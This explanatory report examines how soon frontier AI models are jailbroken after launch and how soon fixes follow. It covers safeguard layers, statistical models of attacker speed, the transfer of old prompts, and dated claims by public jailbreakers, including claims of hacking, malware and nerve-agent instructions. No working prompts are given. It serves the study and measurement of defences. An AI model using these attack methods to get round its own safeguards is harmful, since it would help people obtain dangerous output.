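# How fast new frontier AI models are jailbroken after launch, and how fast the jailbreaks are fixed

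## What the two intervals are and how they are dated

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block, such as code for a cyberattack. It can be one oddly worded message or a long conversation, and it requires only ordinary access to the model. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people have claimed to jailbreak most major AI models within hours or days of release. Developers respond with fixes, and people then look for new jailbreaks.

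The time to first public jailbreak runs from a model's launch to the first public claim, supported by some evidence, that someone jailbroke it. The time to patch runs from the day the developer learned of a jailbreak, or the day someone published it, to the day the attack stopped working. Both are hard to measure, mostly because the events that start and end them are less clear-cut than they sound.

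### What a jailbreak has to get past

Developers of the leading models layer several safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check prompts or answers and block harmful ones. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that filters the model's answer as it streams out and another that reads the user's prompt and can catch attempts to get round the first. Through account monitoring, developers search past conversations for patterns of abuse and restrict or ban the people behind them.

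OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, describes the same layers with one addition. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, so a prompt that works from one account can fail from another.

It matters which layer of protection a claimed jailbreak has beaten. For the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company attacked the main model with the production safeguards switched off, so the scores measure only the model's own refusals. ChatGPT users face both those refusals and the production safeguards. Monitoring works partly after the fact, so a user may get a harmful answer and lose the account later. That answer still counts as a jailbreak when dating the intervals.

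When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, block a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A careless poster could share a screenshot of Opus 4.8's answer and credit it to Fable 5.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which unblocks only requests in the safety margin. These are requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block.

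There is no common threshold for calling a jailbreak universal rather than narrow, so each test sets its own. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, calls an attack universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. The institute reports finding such an attack for every system it had tested, and the answers these attacks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, dated 12 June 2026, defines a universal jailbreak as one that "can very broadly bypass the model's safeguards", and the company wrote that no tester had yet found one for Fable 5. The two statements do not conflict, because they concern different models. But neither definition contains a number, so a technique that works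 on half of a test's requests could be classed as either universal or narrow.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks scores a technique's breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic illustrates the comparison with existing tools using Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, would rate as serious, but one that finds it today rates zero because every scanner detects it.

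### Six dates and an invented model

Six events matter for the two intervals. The table lists them for an invented model, Heron, with invented dates. The bug bounty in the third row is a programme that invites outsiders to report flaws, usually for payment.

| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Launch | The developer opens Heron to the public |
| 4 March | First public claim | A user posts screenshots of a jailbreak |
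| 6 March | Report to the developer | The user submits the prompt to the developer's bug bounty |
| 9 March | Independent confirmation | An unconnected researcher repeats the attack |
| 16 March | Announced fix | The developer says that it has blocked the attack |
| 23 March | Confirmed fix | The researcher tries again and fails |

Heron's time to first public jailbreak is 2 days. A stricter observer who waits for independent confirmation would say 7.

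The time to patch is 17 days from the report to the confirmed fix, or 19 days from publication. It is 10 or 12 days if measured to the fix date the developer gives. All four figures are correct for the same jailbreak, but the longest is almost twice the shortest, so a patch time means little unless its start and end points are given.

The researcher last saw the attack work on 9 March. It no longer worked when somebody checked on 23 March, so it could have stopped working on any day in those two weeks. The developer's announcement narrows down the date, if it is accurate.

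### How each date can mislead

Even launch, which looks like the firmest of the six dates, may not fall on a single day, because large developers now release models in stages. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), access went that day to "a limited set of organizations", with broader availability planned over the coming days. Business customers on the Enterprise plan would then get the model only if their administrators switched it on, as 9to5Mac reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. According to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*, an OpenAI manager wrote on 4 September that the rollout had reached Plus subscribers. They found Astra only in the company's tools for long tasks and for programming, and on 7 September it was still not available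 to them in the ordinary chat window.

If a Plus subscriber had posted a jailbreak of Astra on 6 September, the interval would be three days from the announcement and at most two from the day that subscriber could first have tried. A difference of one day hardly matters over a month, but it matters a great deal for claims about jailbreaks within hours. The announcement is the easiest date to establish and works well enough as the launch date, provided that the date ordinary users got access is given with it.

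Testers can find jailbreaks even before launch, because developers commission red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. If a tester had broken Heron on 20 February, the interval from launch to first jailbreak would be minus 10 days, but the public interval would still be 2 days because the finding stayed private. Such findings seldom come with dates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra mentions internal and external jailbreak testing and fixes for the problems found, but gives no date for any jailbreak. Fixing weaknesses before launch can lengthen the public interval, because the public can no longer find them soon after release.

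How soon someone first publicly claims a jailbreak depends heavily on what they asked the model to do. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies have invested in defending against a subset of harmful requests, and that his team took about 10 minutes to unblock requests outside it. A system card, the safety document that a developer publishes at launch, can therefore be correct that a model is robust against some requests, even if screenshots of it complying with others appear the same day. Someone may also have broken the model sooner and told nobody, or told only a private chat group, so the earliest post that a search finds gives an upper limit on the time the first jailbreak took.

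Posters and developers often disagree about whether a claim describes a real jailbreak. A poster gains attention from a dramatic claim, while a developer would rather call it trivial. When the US government acted on a reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Independent confirmation would settle many such disputes, but if an outsider tries the attack a week later and it fails, either the claim was false or the developer has already fixed the problem.

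The report to the developer is usually private, and how the finder handles it can distort both intervals. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. If Heron's finder had reported the jailbreak to the developer on 4 March and published it only on 23 March, the time to first public jailbreak would have been 21 days instead of 2, even though the model was just as easy to break. The time to patch, counted from publication, would have been zero.

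"Fixed" is the least precise of these terms. In its weakest sense, it means that the exact prompt someone posted no longer works, though changing a few words may make it work again. It can also mean that paraphrases of the prompt fail, or that every prompt relying on the same trick fails. Two tests that OpenAI ran on Astra show how much these meanings differ. One uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. A high refusal rate on this test shows mainly that known attacks fail, although half the prompts are closer to new attacks because they came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. The other test uses attackers that read the model's replies and change tactics over several turns. The attackers get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

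That rule matters for fixes that work most of the time. Anthropic says that an improved classifier blocks the technique reported against Fable 5 in over 99% of cases. If as many as 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation is not a forecast for Fable 5, because real attempts resemble one another and, according to Anthropic, what does get through lacks the detail an attacker would need. Still, anyone who reports that an attack "stopped working" should also report how many times it was tried.

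Outsiders test fixes less often than developers announce them. For Fable 5, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, judged both versions extraordinarily strong. A jailbreak fixed in one model can also work again in a later one, so OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. For an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, the second interval has no end because the developer cannot change copies that people have already taken. The UK AI Security Institute states that nobody can patch jailbreaks in such models.

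### Models with no known jailbreak

Some models have no known public jailbreak, or none of the kind in question. Only the minimum length of their interval is known, and statisticians call such a value censored. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, so its interval for universal jailbreaks would be recorded as "at least 21 days". That overstates the evidence, because a government order took the model off the market on 12 June and the public could not attack it for most of those 21 days. The interval for narrow jailbreaks is different, because news of a reported bypass was out by 12 June.

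Leaving out models that have not yet been jailbroken biases the average. In an invented example of five models, four were jailbroken after 1, 2, 4 and 9 days, and the fifth is still unbroken after 60. The four known intervals average 4 days. Counting the fifth model at 60 days raises the average to 15.2, and the true average must be higher still. The median of all five is 4 days no matter how long the fifth model lasts, so the median is the safer summary as long as fewer than half the models remain unbroken.

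The bias is worst for recent models. A model that launched 30 days ago cannot yet have an interval of 40 days, so a list of completed intervals makes the newest models look quick to break. Such a list could hide a real increase in the time to jailbreak between 2023 and 2026. Patch times have the same problem, because a jailbreak that still works has no patch time. A long period without a reported jailbreak may also mean only that few people tried, so an obscure model can go unbroken for a year even if it isn't hard to break.

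Different kinds of evidence fill in different parts of the table. Posts by individuals are time-stamped, so they date the first public claim, but a post alone cannot show when the developer heard of the attack or when the attack stopped working. Security firms also publish dated reports, and careful firms include the day they told the developer. Prize contests and expert tests measure expert-hours, the time skilled testers work before they find a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute reports 10 minutes for one system and over 7 hours for another released six months later. These times measure how hard the systems were to break, and either could have been jailbroken on its first day. Experiments on fixes measure repair time in the laboratory, which leaves out the days a company may need to assess a report and release a change. A case with a full public record, such as that of Fable 5, can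 supply most of the six dates, but only for one model. Theory supplies no dates, but it gives reasons to expect the first interval to be short.

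## Why the first jailbreak of a new model comes quickly

The first public jailbreak of a new model happens as soon as one person gets any kind of blocked output and publishes it. Its timing therefore depends on how quickly the fastest attacker succeeds with the easiest request, much more than on how long a typical attacker needs for a typical request.

### The first of many attackers

Suppose that N people start attacking a new model when it launches. They work independently, and the time each takes to first succeed follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so someone who has failed for hours is as likely to succeed in the next minute as someone who has just started. The probability that one attacker has not succeeded by time t is e^(−t/m), so the probability that none of the N has succeeded is e^(−Nt/m). The time until the first success by any of them is therefore also exponentially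 distributed, with mean m/N.

The UK AI Security Institute's times for two systems, 10 minutes and over 7 hours, can serve as rough estimates of m. Each is a single timing, so it estimates the mean poorly, but it gives the right order of magnitude. The table assumes 50 attackers.

| Mean time for one attacker | Expected first success among 50 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 7 hours | 8.4 minutes |
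| 12,000 hours | 240 hours, or 30 days at 8 hours a day |

The second system is 42 times as hard to break as the first, yet reporters would describe both as "jailbroken on launch day". The chance that all 50 attackers are still failing after an hour is less than 1 in 1,000.

In the last row, the expected time to the first success is 30 days. At 8 hours a day, each of the 50 attackers works 240 hours in that time, so the mean for one attacker would have to be 50 × 240 = 12,000 hours. That is about six years of full-time work for one person, and about 1,700 times the 7 hours in the row above. Even then, there would be about a one-in-five chance of a success within the first week. Fifty attackers is also a small number for a flagship model. With 5,000, the mean would have to be 1.2 million hours.

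Easy requests, like extra attackers, make the first jailbreak come sooner. For one model, the speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* gives jailbreak times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. If 50 attackers split evenly between the two, the first success comes after 23 seconds on average, and 30 times out of 31 it is on one of the easier requests. Doubling the time needed to jailbreak the biological safeguards would delay that first success by less than half a second. A developer can therefore make progress on the most dangerous requests while barely changing the date of the first public jailbreak.

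### Where the simple model goes wrong

The simple model assumes that an attacker has the same chance of success on every try. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that this may not be true when attackers adapt or when requests differ in difficulty. Both are normal after a launch. The model's other assumptions are also doubtful.

Attackers copy each other, so they are not independent. Fifty people who paste the same prompt from the same forum are closer to one attacker than to fifty. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by FAR.AI, corrects for a similar problem in estimating the cost of breaking a model. Its attacks combine known techniques, and it discounts combinations that share many techniques. The same formula works as a rough guide for attackers. If every pair of attackers has a fraction ρ of its methods in common, N attackers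 count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). With ρ at 0.2, 50 attackers count as 4.6, and the expected time to the first success on the 7-hour system rises from 8.4 minutes to about 91 minutes, which is still on launch day. Adding more people then hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 5.

Differences in skill among attackers make the first jailbreak come sooner. If 49 amateurs would each need 100 hours on average and one expert would need 2, the first success would take about 1 hour on average, because the attackers' success rates add up and the expert supplies half of the total. If all 50 were equally skilled and each needed about 98 hours, the average for the mixed group, the first success would take nearly 2 hours.

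The gap between skilled and unskilled attackers can be large. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations of jailbreak techniques at random and had one experienced red-teamer choose another 500. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. On SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%.

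An attacker's chance of success also changes over time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes automated attacks that revise their prompts step by step. For one type of attack, 247 of the 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and the number of new successes had fallen sharply by the third. If attackers tend to either succeed early or struggle for a long time, the long struggles make up most of the mean time to success, m, and the first success among 50 people comes sooner than m/50.

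The assumption that every attacker would eventually succeed is a more serious problem. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures time to first jailbreak as the number of strategies an attacker tries before one works, and sets it to infinity if none works within the budget. Dividing an infinite mean by 50 still gives infinity, so adding attackers doesn't help if no available method can unblock the request.

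*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every try, many others succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. The paper's statistical model needs a separate group of requests with a success rate of zero, although 100 failures are also compatible with a rate of up to about 3% per try. Because the requests differ so much, an average success rate describes none of them well. The first public jailbreak will almost always come from the requests that succeed on nearly every try.

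Some models may have no cheap universal jailbreak. None of the 1,500 combinations that Timm and colleagues tried was universal against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would spend at least $14,200 to find one in a given domain. Finding one for Grok 4.5 cost about $58. They did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Someone with the money to run such an attack might still break either model.

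Fable 5 withstood every combination in that test but was jailbroken hundreds of times in the red-team study. This is in large part because Timm and colleagues were looking for one technique that works on most requests in a domain, while the red-team study counted individual successes. Attackers find narrow jailbreaks much sooner than universal ones. Suppose ten attackers each take a different request and each need an hour on average to succeed. The first success comes after 6 minutes on average, and the eighth, which would take the group past a 75% threshold, comes after about 86 minutes. A universal jailbreak is harder still, because a single technique has to work on all eight requests.

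### Old attacks on new models

Real attackers already know what worked on earlier models, unlike those in the simple model, who start from nothing at launch. Anyone with a saved collection of prompts can try them as soon as the new model is released. If each of 100 saved prompts had a 2% chance of working, independently of the others, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would work. Overlap between the prompts lowers that chance, but the search may still take only minutes. In the UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute break, for example, the team used a public attack it already knew.

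A jailbreak transfers when a prompt that works on one model also works on another. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites early experiments in which prompts developed on two smaller models, Vicuna and Guanaco, worked on GPT-4 and Claude-1 over 45% of the time and on GPT-3.5 over 85% of the time. These results are weak evidence about a 2026 model protected by classifiers, because they come from much earlier models.

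In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that how well a jailbreak transfers to another model depends on how strong it is on the original model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. To test this, they trained the original model on the target model's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks developed on it then transferred better. Successive versions of one developer's model are probably very similar, so a jailbreak that worked on the last version may be especially likely to work on the new one, unless the developer has fixed the weakness.

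Developers block prompts that circulate widely, so exact copies often fail. Timm and colleagues expected this and mostly adapted public techniques instead of copying them. They think a technique's underlying mechanism carries over to a new model when the prompt is constructed differently. Their 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, far too many for a developer to block one at a time.

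The results for two versions of Grok show that repairs between releases can be uneven. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number of universal jailbreaks or more. Anyone who had kept the combinations that worked on Grok 4.3 would have had a good chance of breaking Grok 4.5 on the first day. The same collection contained no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or for their successors, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it offered no such advantage against those newer models.

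### The honeymoon in ordinary software

Security researchers have a longer record of a similar interval, the time from a program's release to the discovery of its first vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Software engineers generally expect people to find bugs fastest just after release, while the easy ones are still there. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) tested whether that also holds for vulnerabilities. They examined vulnerabilities that became public between January 1999 and January 2008 in 700 releases of 38 widely used packages, including operating systems, browsers and server programs.

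For each software release, Clark and colleagues compared the wait from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability with the wait from the first to the second. The first wait was longer in 431 releases, or 62%. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, rising to 1.8 for major releases. If people found vulnerabilities at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer in about half of the releases and the median ratio would be 1. If they found the easy flaws first, the first wait would usually be shorter. Clark and colleagues call the period before the first reported vulnerability the honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days.

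The exact ratio is less certain than the direction. The study gives separate medians of 1.23 for open-source and 1.48 for closed-source software, but its overall median is higher than both, which seems inconsistent.

Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon to attackers' need to become familiar with a new system. They found that 77% of first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions. People had overlooked these flaws for at least one whole release, so the flaws were evidently not easy to find. The honeymoon ratio for flaws in older code was only about half that for flaws new to the release, which suggests that attackers work faster on code they already know.

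Some releases had no honeymoon because they contained a vulnerability that was already public. On the day Microsoft released Windows 7, for example, researchers found that several Windows XP viruses worked on it. The study gives the share of such cases as 21%, but its text and table differ on what this is a share of. Including these cases cuts the median honeymoon to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so the effect disappears. An old prompt that works on a new AI model counts as a jailbreak of that model, so 83 days is the fairer comparison. That is still far longer than the hours or days that people claim for AI models.

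Old attacks and publicity give attackers a head start in both software security and AI jailbreaking. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that attacks become more frequent in the short run after someone publishes a software flaw or releases a patch for it. A published jailbreak similarly helps other attackers against both the same model and the next one.

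The analogy is weaker for what attackers have to learn. An attacker may need months to understand a new program's code, but a new chatbot takes requests in plain language, as the previous one did, so attackers are already familiar with it on launch day. Clark and colleagues also suggest that the first vulnerability found in a program may draw in more attackers. A flagship AI model attracts them from the start. Software flaws can go unnoticed for years when few people are looking. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) found that a vulnerability in open-source code typically remained undetected for 218 weeks, although GitHub says its method probably overstates the time.

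A lower standard of proof for jailbreaks also explains part of the gap between 83 days and a few hours. Clark and colleagues counted a vulnerability only if someone had demonstrated a practical exploit, while a screenshot may be enough for a first public claim of a jailbreak.

The two fields may also differ in how a system's security changes with age. In Clark and colleagues' study, reused code is a liability because attackers have had time to study it. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Attackers had the same year to study those defences, but familiarity with a system helps them only until the developer fixes its known weaknesses.

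## Jailbreaks posted by individuals after launches, 2023 to 2026

Many claims that someone jailbroke a new model within hours began as posts on X (formerly Twitter). Most of the posts about specific launches come from two people. Alex Albert wrote those about GPT-4 in 2023, and a pseudonymous poster called Pliny the Liberator has written most of the later ones.

### GPT-4's first week

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Albert, then a computer science student at the University of Washington, ran a website that collected jailbreak prompts for earlier models, and he tried all of them, about 70, on GPT-4. On the night of 15 March, he wrote in *Report #4* of his newsletter, headed "GPT-4 has ruined jailbreaks", that he still considered only seven of them high-quality jailbreaks. Most of the others could get GPT-4 to swear or tell slightly offensive jokes, but it refused when he asked for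 something like instructions for building a weapon.

A few hours after the issue went out on 16 March 2023, Albert posted a new jailbreak, built on an idea from another user, Vaibhav Kumar. The post showed GPT-4 writing instructions for hacking someone's computer. *Report #5* (Albert, 2023) recounts that the post drew over 1.4 million views and that Albert published two more jailbreaks on 18 March.

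GPT-4's time to first public jailbreak is therefore two days if only new techniques count. The one-day figure in the headline of VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch* doesn't fit the date on Albert's post. But old prompts should count too, and that makes the time about one day, because Albert's Wednesday newsletter mentions a Twitter thread in which he had already discussed his test of them.

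OpenAI had made about nine in ten of the collected prompts much less useful, but it would have had to stop the other seven as well to delay the first jailbreak by even one more day.

Albert told VentureBeat that the new jailbreak took him about a day to think through and generalize. After the first idea, the hardest part was making it work for all kinds of requests. That day does not include Kumar's work, which began earlier. According to Albert, Kumar had tried to contact OpenAI about the technique weeks before the post, and therefore before GPT-4 launched. If OpenAI read the message, a time to patch counted from the first report would start before the launch.

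### Pliny the Liberator

After 2023, the record depends mostly on Pliny. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a prompt that got round its restrictions at 2:29 p.m., according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024). That interval of about four hours is the shortest for which both times are known. VentureBeat's examples of what the prompt unblocked, explicit song lyrics and attempted diagnoses from X-ray images, are mild.

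Pliny told VentureBeat that he had been jailbreaking models for about nine months and had never jailbroken anything before. The article also says that he founded an online community for jailbreakers in May 2023, about a year before the interview, so one of the two claims must be wrong. He said he jailbreaks models because he dislikes being told that he can't do something and wants to show that guardrails are "relatively fruitless endeavors". He also did paid contract work that included red-teaming, for which a reputation for breaking every new model quickly is presumably useful.

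Soon after the GPT-4o post, he put a jailbroken custom version of the model on the ChatGPT website, and OpenAI removed it within hours (Tom's Hardware, *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*). By December 2025 he was leading a group of 28 hackers, according to *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a Latent Space podcast episode in which he appeared.

Pliny's best-documented claim from 2025 concerns gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released on 5 August. The next day, 6 August, he posted screenshots that appeared to show the models giving instructions for making methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails and the nerve agent VX, and for writing malware. *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025) reports that he made the claim within hours of the launch. But the article dates the launch to 7 August, a day after the post it reproduces, so it doesn't establish how many hours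 passed.

Gülen reported that Pliny's method for gpt-oss was the same basic approach Pliny had used on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The approach had therefore lasted about 15 months across several OpenAI models, though Pliny wrote that it "took some tweakin". His public collection of prompts had over 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, so many other people could start from the same prompts when a new model launched.

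### The dated claims

The table lists models that an individual claimed to have jailbroken, and recent models for which no dated claim was found. "Undated" means Pliny claimed a jailbreak but the day of his claim is not established.

| Model | Launch | First claim | Interval | Output claimed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, old prompts | 14 March 2023 | 15 March 2023, Albert | 1 day | Not specified | His count: 7 of about 70 worked well |
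| GPT-4, new technique | 14 March 2023 | 16 March 2023, Albert | 2 days | Instructions for hacking a computer | Sample answer |
| Claude 3 Opus and Haiku | March 2024 | Undated, Pliny | Unknown | Not specified | His word in an interview |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 May 2024, Pliny | 4 hours | Explicit lyrics, X-ray diagnoses | Published prompt |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025, Pliny | 1 day | Instructions for a drug, firebombs, a nerve agent and malware | Screenshots |
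| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Undated, Pliny | Unknown | Not specified | Link in a review |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Undated, Pliny | Unknown | Not specified | Mention in a review |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Shortly after launch, Pliny | Days at most | Disputed | His post |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | None found | Unknown | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | None found | Unknown | | |
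| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | None found | Unknown | | |

Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and gpt-oss have a jailbreak claim with a date. No account of these claims names an outsider who repeated the attack. Some readers of the GPT-4o post very likely repeated it, since Pliny had published the whole prompt. VentureBeat describes the prompt as working for anyone who pasted it into ChatGPT, but names nobody who tried it.

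The gpt-oss claim is the easiest of the three to check today. OpenAI can change the models behind ChatGPT at any time, so a test of GPT-4o a month after Pliny's post might have failed even if his jailbreak had worked when he posted it. A downloaded copy of gpt-oss stays as it was on 5 August 2025, so anyone with the prompt and the same settings could still repeat the test.

Several claims are too vague to date. In the 2024 interview, Pliny named Claude Opus as the source of his favourite jailbreak and listed Haiku (a smaller Claude model), Google's gemini-pro and GPT-4o among the easiest models to break. Google had used the Gemini Pro name for more than one version by then, so the claim about gemini-pro can't be matched to a launch date. Gülen writes that Pliny had jailbroken nearly every major OpenAI release of the previous year and a half within hours or days. That period includes o1, which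 OpenAI first released in September 2024, but the statement doesn't give a date for any single model. It also doesn't identify the exceptions, which would be the most useful cases for learning whether some models take longer to jailbreak.

The claims about the Claude 4 family come second-hand from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews major releases. His review *Claude Opus 4.5* links to a Pliny jailbreak of that model, and *Claude Opus 4.6* has a section headed "Pliny Can Still Jailbreak Everything". SecurityWeek reported that, shortly after Claude Fable 5's release, Pliny claimed to have bypassed its safeguards, but Anthropic disputes this.

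GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 are missing from the table because the reports on them came from security firms.

### What a post can establish

A genuine screenshot with a time stamp proves that somebody had bypassed some safeguard by that time, so the interval since launch is an upper bound on the time to the first jailbreak. This hardly matters for GPT-4o, which was jailbroken within four hours of launch. Posts are therefore good evidence that a model was jailbroken quickly but poor evidence that it resisted jailbreaks for long, because even if the first post appeared after 60 days, somebody could have jailbroken the model privately on the first afternoon.

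Severity is much harder to judge from a post. The table counts both GPT-4o's explicit lyrics and gpt-oss's nerve-agent instructions as jailbreaks, though the latter could do far more harm. A screenshot also doesn't show whether the answer is correct. A recipe with a missing step or the wrong reagent looks just as alarming to a reader who doesn't know chemistry, and posters have little reason to have the answer checked. Albert thought the danger from GPT-4 was small, and told VentureBeat that the safety concerns about current models were "overplayed".

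OpenAI assessed severity more fully before it released gpt-oss. It retrained the larger of the two models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process it calls worst-case fine-tuning. According to Gülen, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the models did not exceed its high-risk thresholds. If that is right, a jailbroken gpt-oss should not be a major danger in those two fields either, because a prompt can hardly draw out more than retraining would. The retraining focused on other fields than chemistry, so it is weaker evidence about the nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon. The conclusion is also OpenAI's judgement of its own product.

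Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The framework covers attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so it would apply only to the hacking instructions and malware in the table. A screenshot alone would give an assessor little basis for rating even those, whether under this framework or Anthropic's draft scale.

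Posts are also weak evidence of how reliably a jailbreak works. Albert claimed that his jailbreak got round GPT-4's filters "every time", but his post showed one example. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts would not rule out a failure rate of one in seven, because a technique that succeeds on 86% of attempts has about a 5% chance of producing such a run (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Posters seldom say how many attempts they made before the one in the screenshot, which weakens the evidence further.

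Of these three, only effort can be partly inferred from the interval. If Pliny worked alone on GPT-4o, he can't have spent more than four hours on it after launch. That limit excludes his earlier preparation, which by May 2024 included several months of practice and a stock of prompts. A newcomer might have failed in the same four hours. For GPT-4, Albert estimated a day's work, about half of the two-day interval, and he gave that estimate only because a journalist asked him about the challenges he had faced.

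### Failures that nobody posts

People post jailbreaks that worked and rarely post failed attempts, which would attract little attention. Albert's test of his old prompts is an exception. He reported in his newsletter that about 63 of the 70 fell short, which is better evidence of how GPT-4 differed from its predecessor than his famous post of the next day.

Suppose 20 capable people attack each of two models on launch day, and 15 succeed on the first model but only one succeeds on the second. Somebody posts a screenshot in both cases, so both models are recorded as jailbroken on day one. A developer would want to know about this difference after a year of work on safeguards, but the posts don't show it because they leave out the failed attempts.

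Press coverage is a second source of bias. Reporters are less likely to cover a jailbreak that takes three weeks than one on launch day, because by then they have moved on to another model. The four-hour figure for GPT-4o is so precise because a journalist looked up the times of both the launch and the jailbreak. Slower jailbreaks of less prominent models may well have been posted on X without anyone matching them to a launch. The dated jailbreaks in the table are therefore probably faster than those in a complete record would be.

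A model with no claimed jailbreak may still be easy to jailbreak. The search found no dated post by an individual claiming to have jailbroken Grok 4.5, but Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for it cheaply. A blank row can mean that people tried and failed, that few people tried, or that someone succeeded but the post is hard to find.

### A record that depends on one person

Pliny made all the claims in the table that date from after 2023. He attacks one model after another with related methods, which makes the results easier to compare than posts from a changing group of people would be. If he tried every major model on the day it came out and reported how long each one took, including the failures, his posts would amount to an informal test series.

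He has made no such commitment, and his choices affect what the record contains. He turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic, according to Latent Space. In 2024 he told VentureBeat that the hardest systems to jailbreak were those with restricted input, such as voice only, and those with strict filters that wipe the whole conversation, such as DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot. Neither DeepSeek nor Copilot appears in the table. If he spends less time on systems that frustrate him, the record will over-represent models that are easy to jailbreak.

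Accidents of timing can also outweigh differences between models. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in the middle of a Pacific morning. A finder who slept through the first eight hours after launch and then needed the same four hours would have posted after 12 hours, tripling the interval even though the model was no harder to break.

Pliny's skill has presumably changed too. If a new model is twice as hard to jailbreak as the last one and he has become twice as fast, the interval stays the same and doesn't show the developer's progress. The interval could also rise because he lost interest. If he reliably broke new models in four hours and the next-fastest person who posts needed three days, his retirement would raise the typical interval from four hours to three days. A chart would then appear to show a large improvement in AI safety, even though the models were no harder to jailbreak.

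### When finders stay silent

On 24 July 2026, Pliny said he had a technique that worked on all models and that he was withholding it for a disclosure period. Outsiders can't check this claim without the technique. The table leaves it out because it doesn't date a jailbreak of any particular model.

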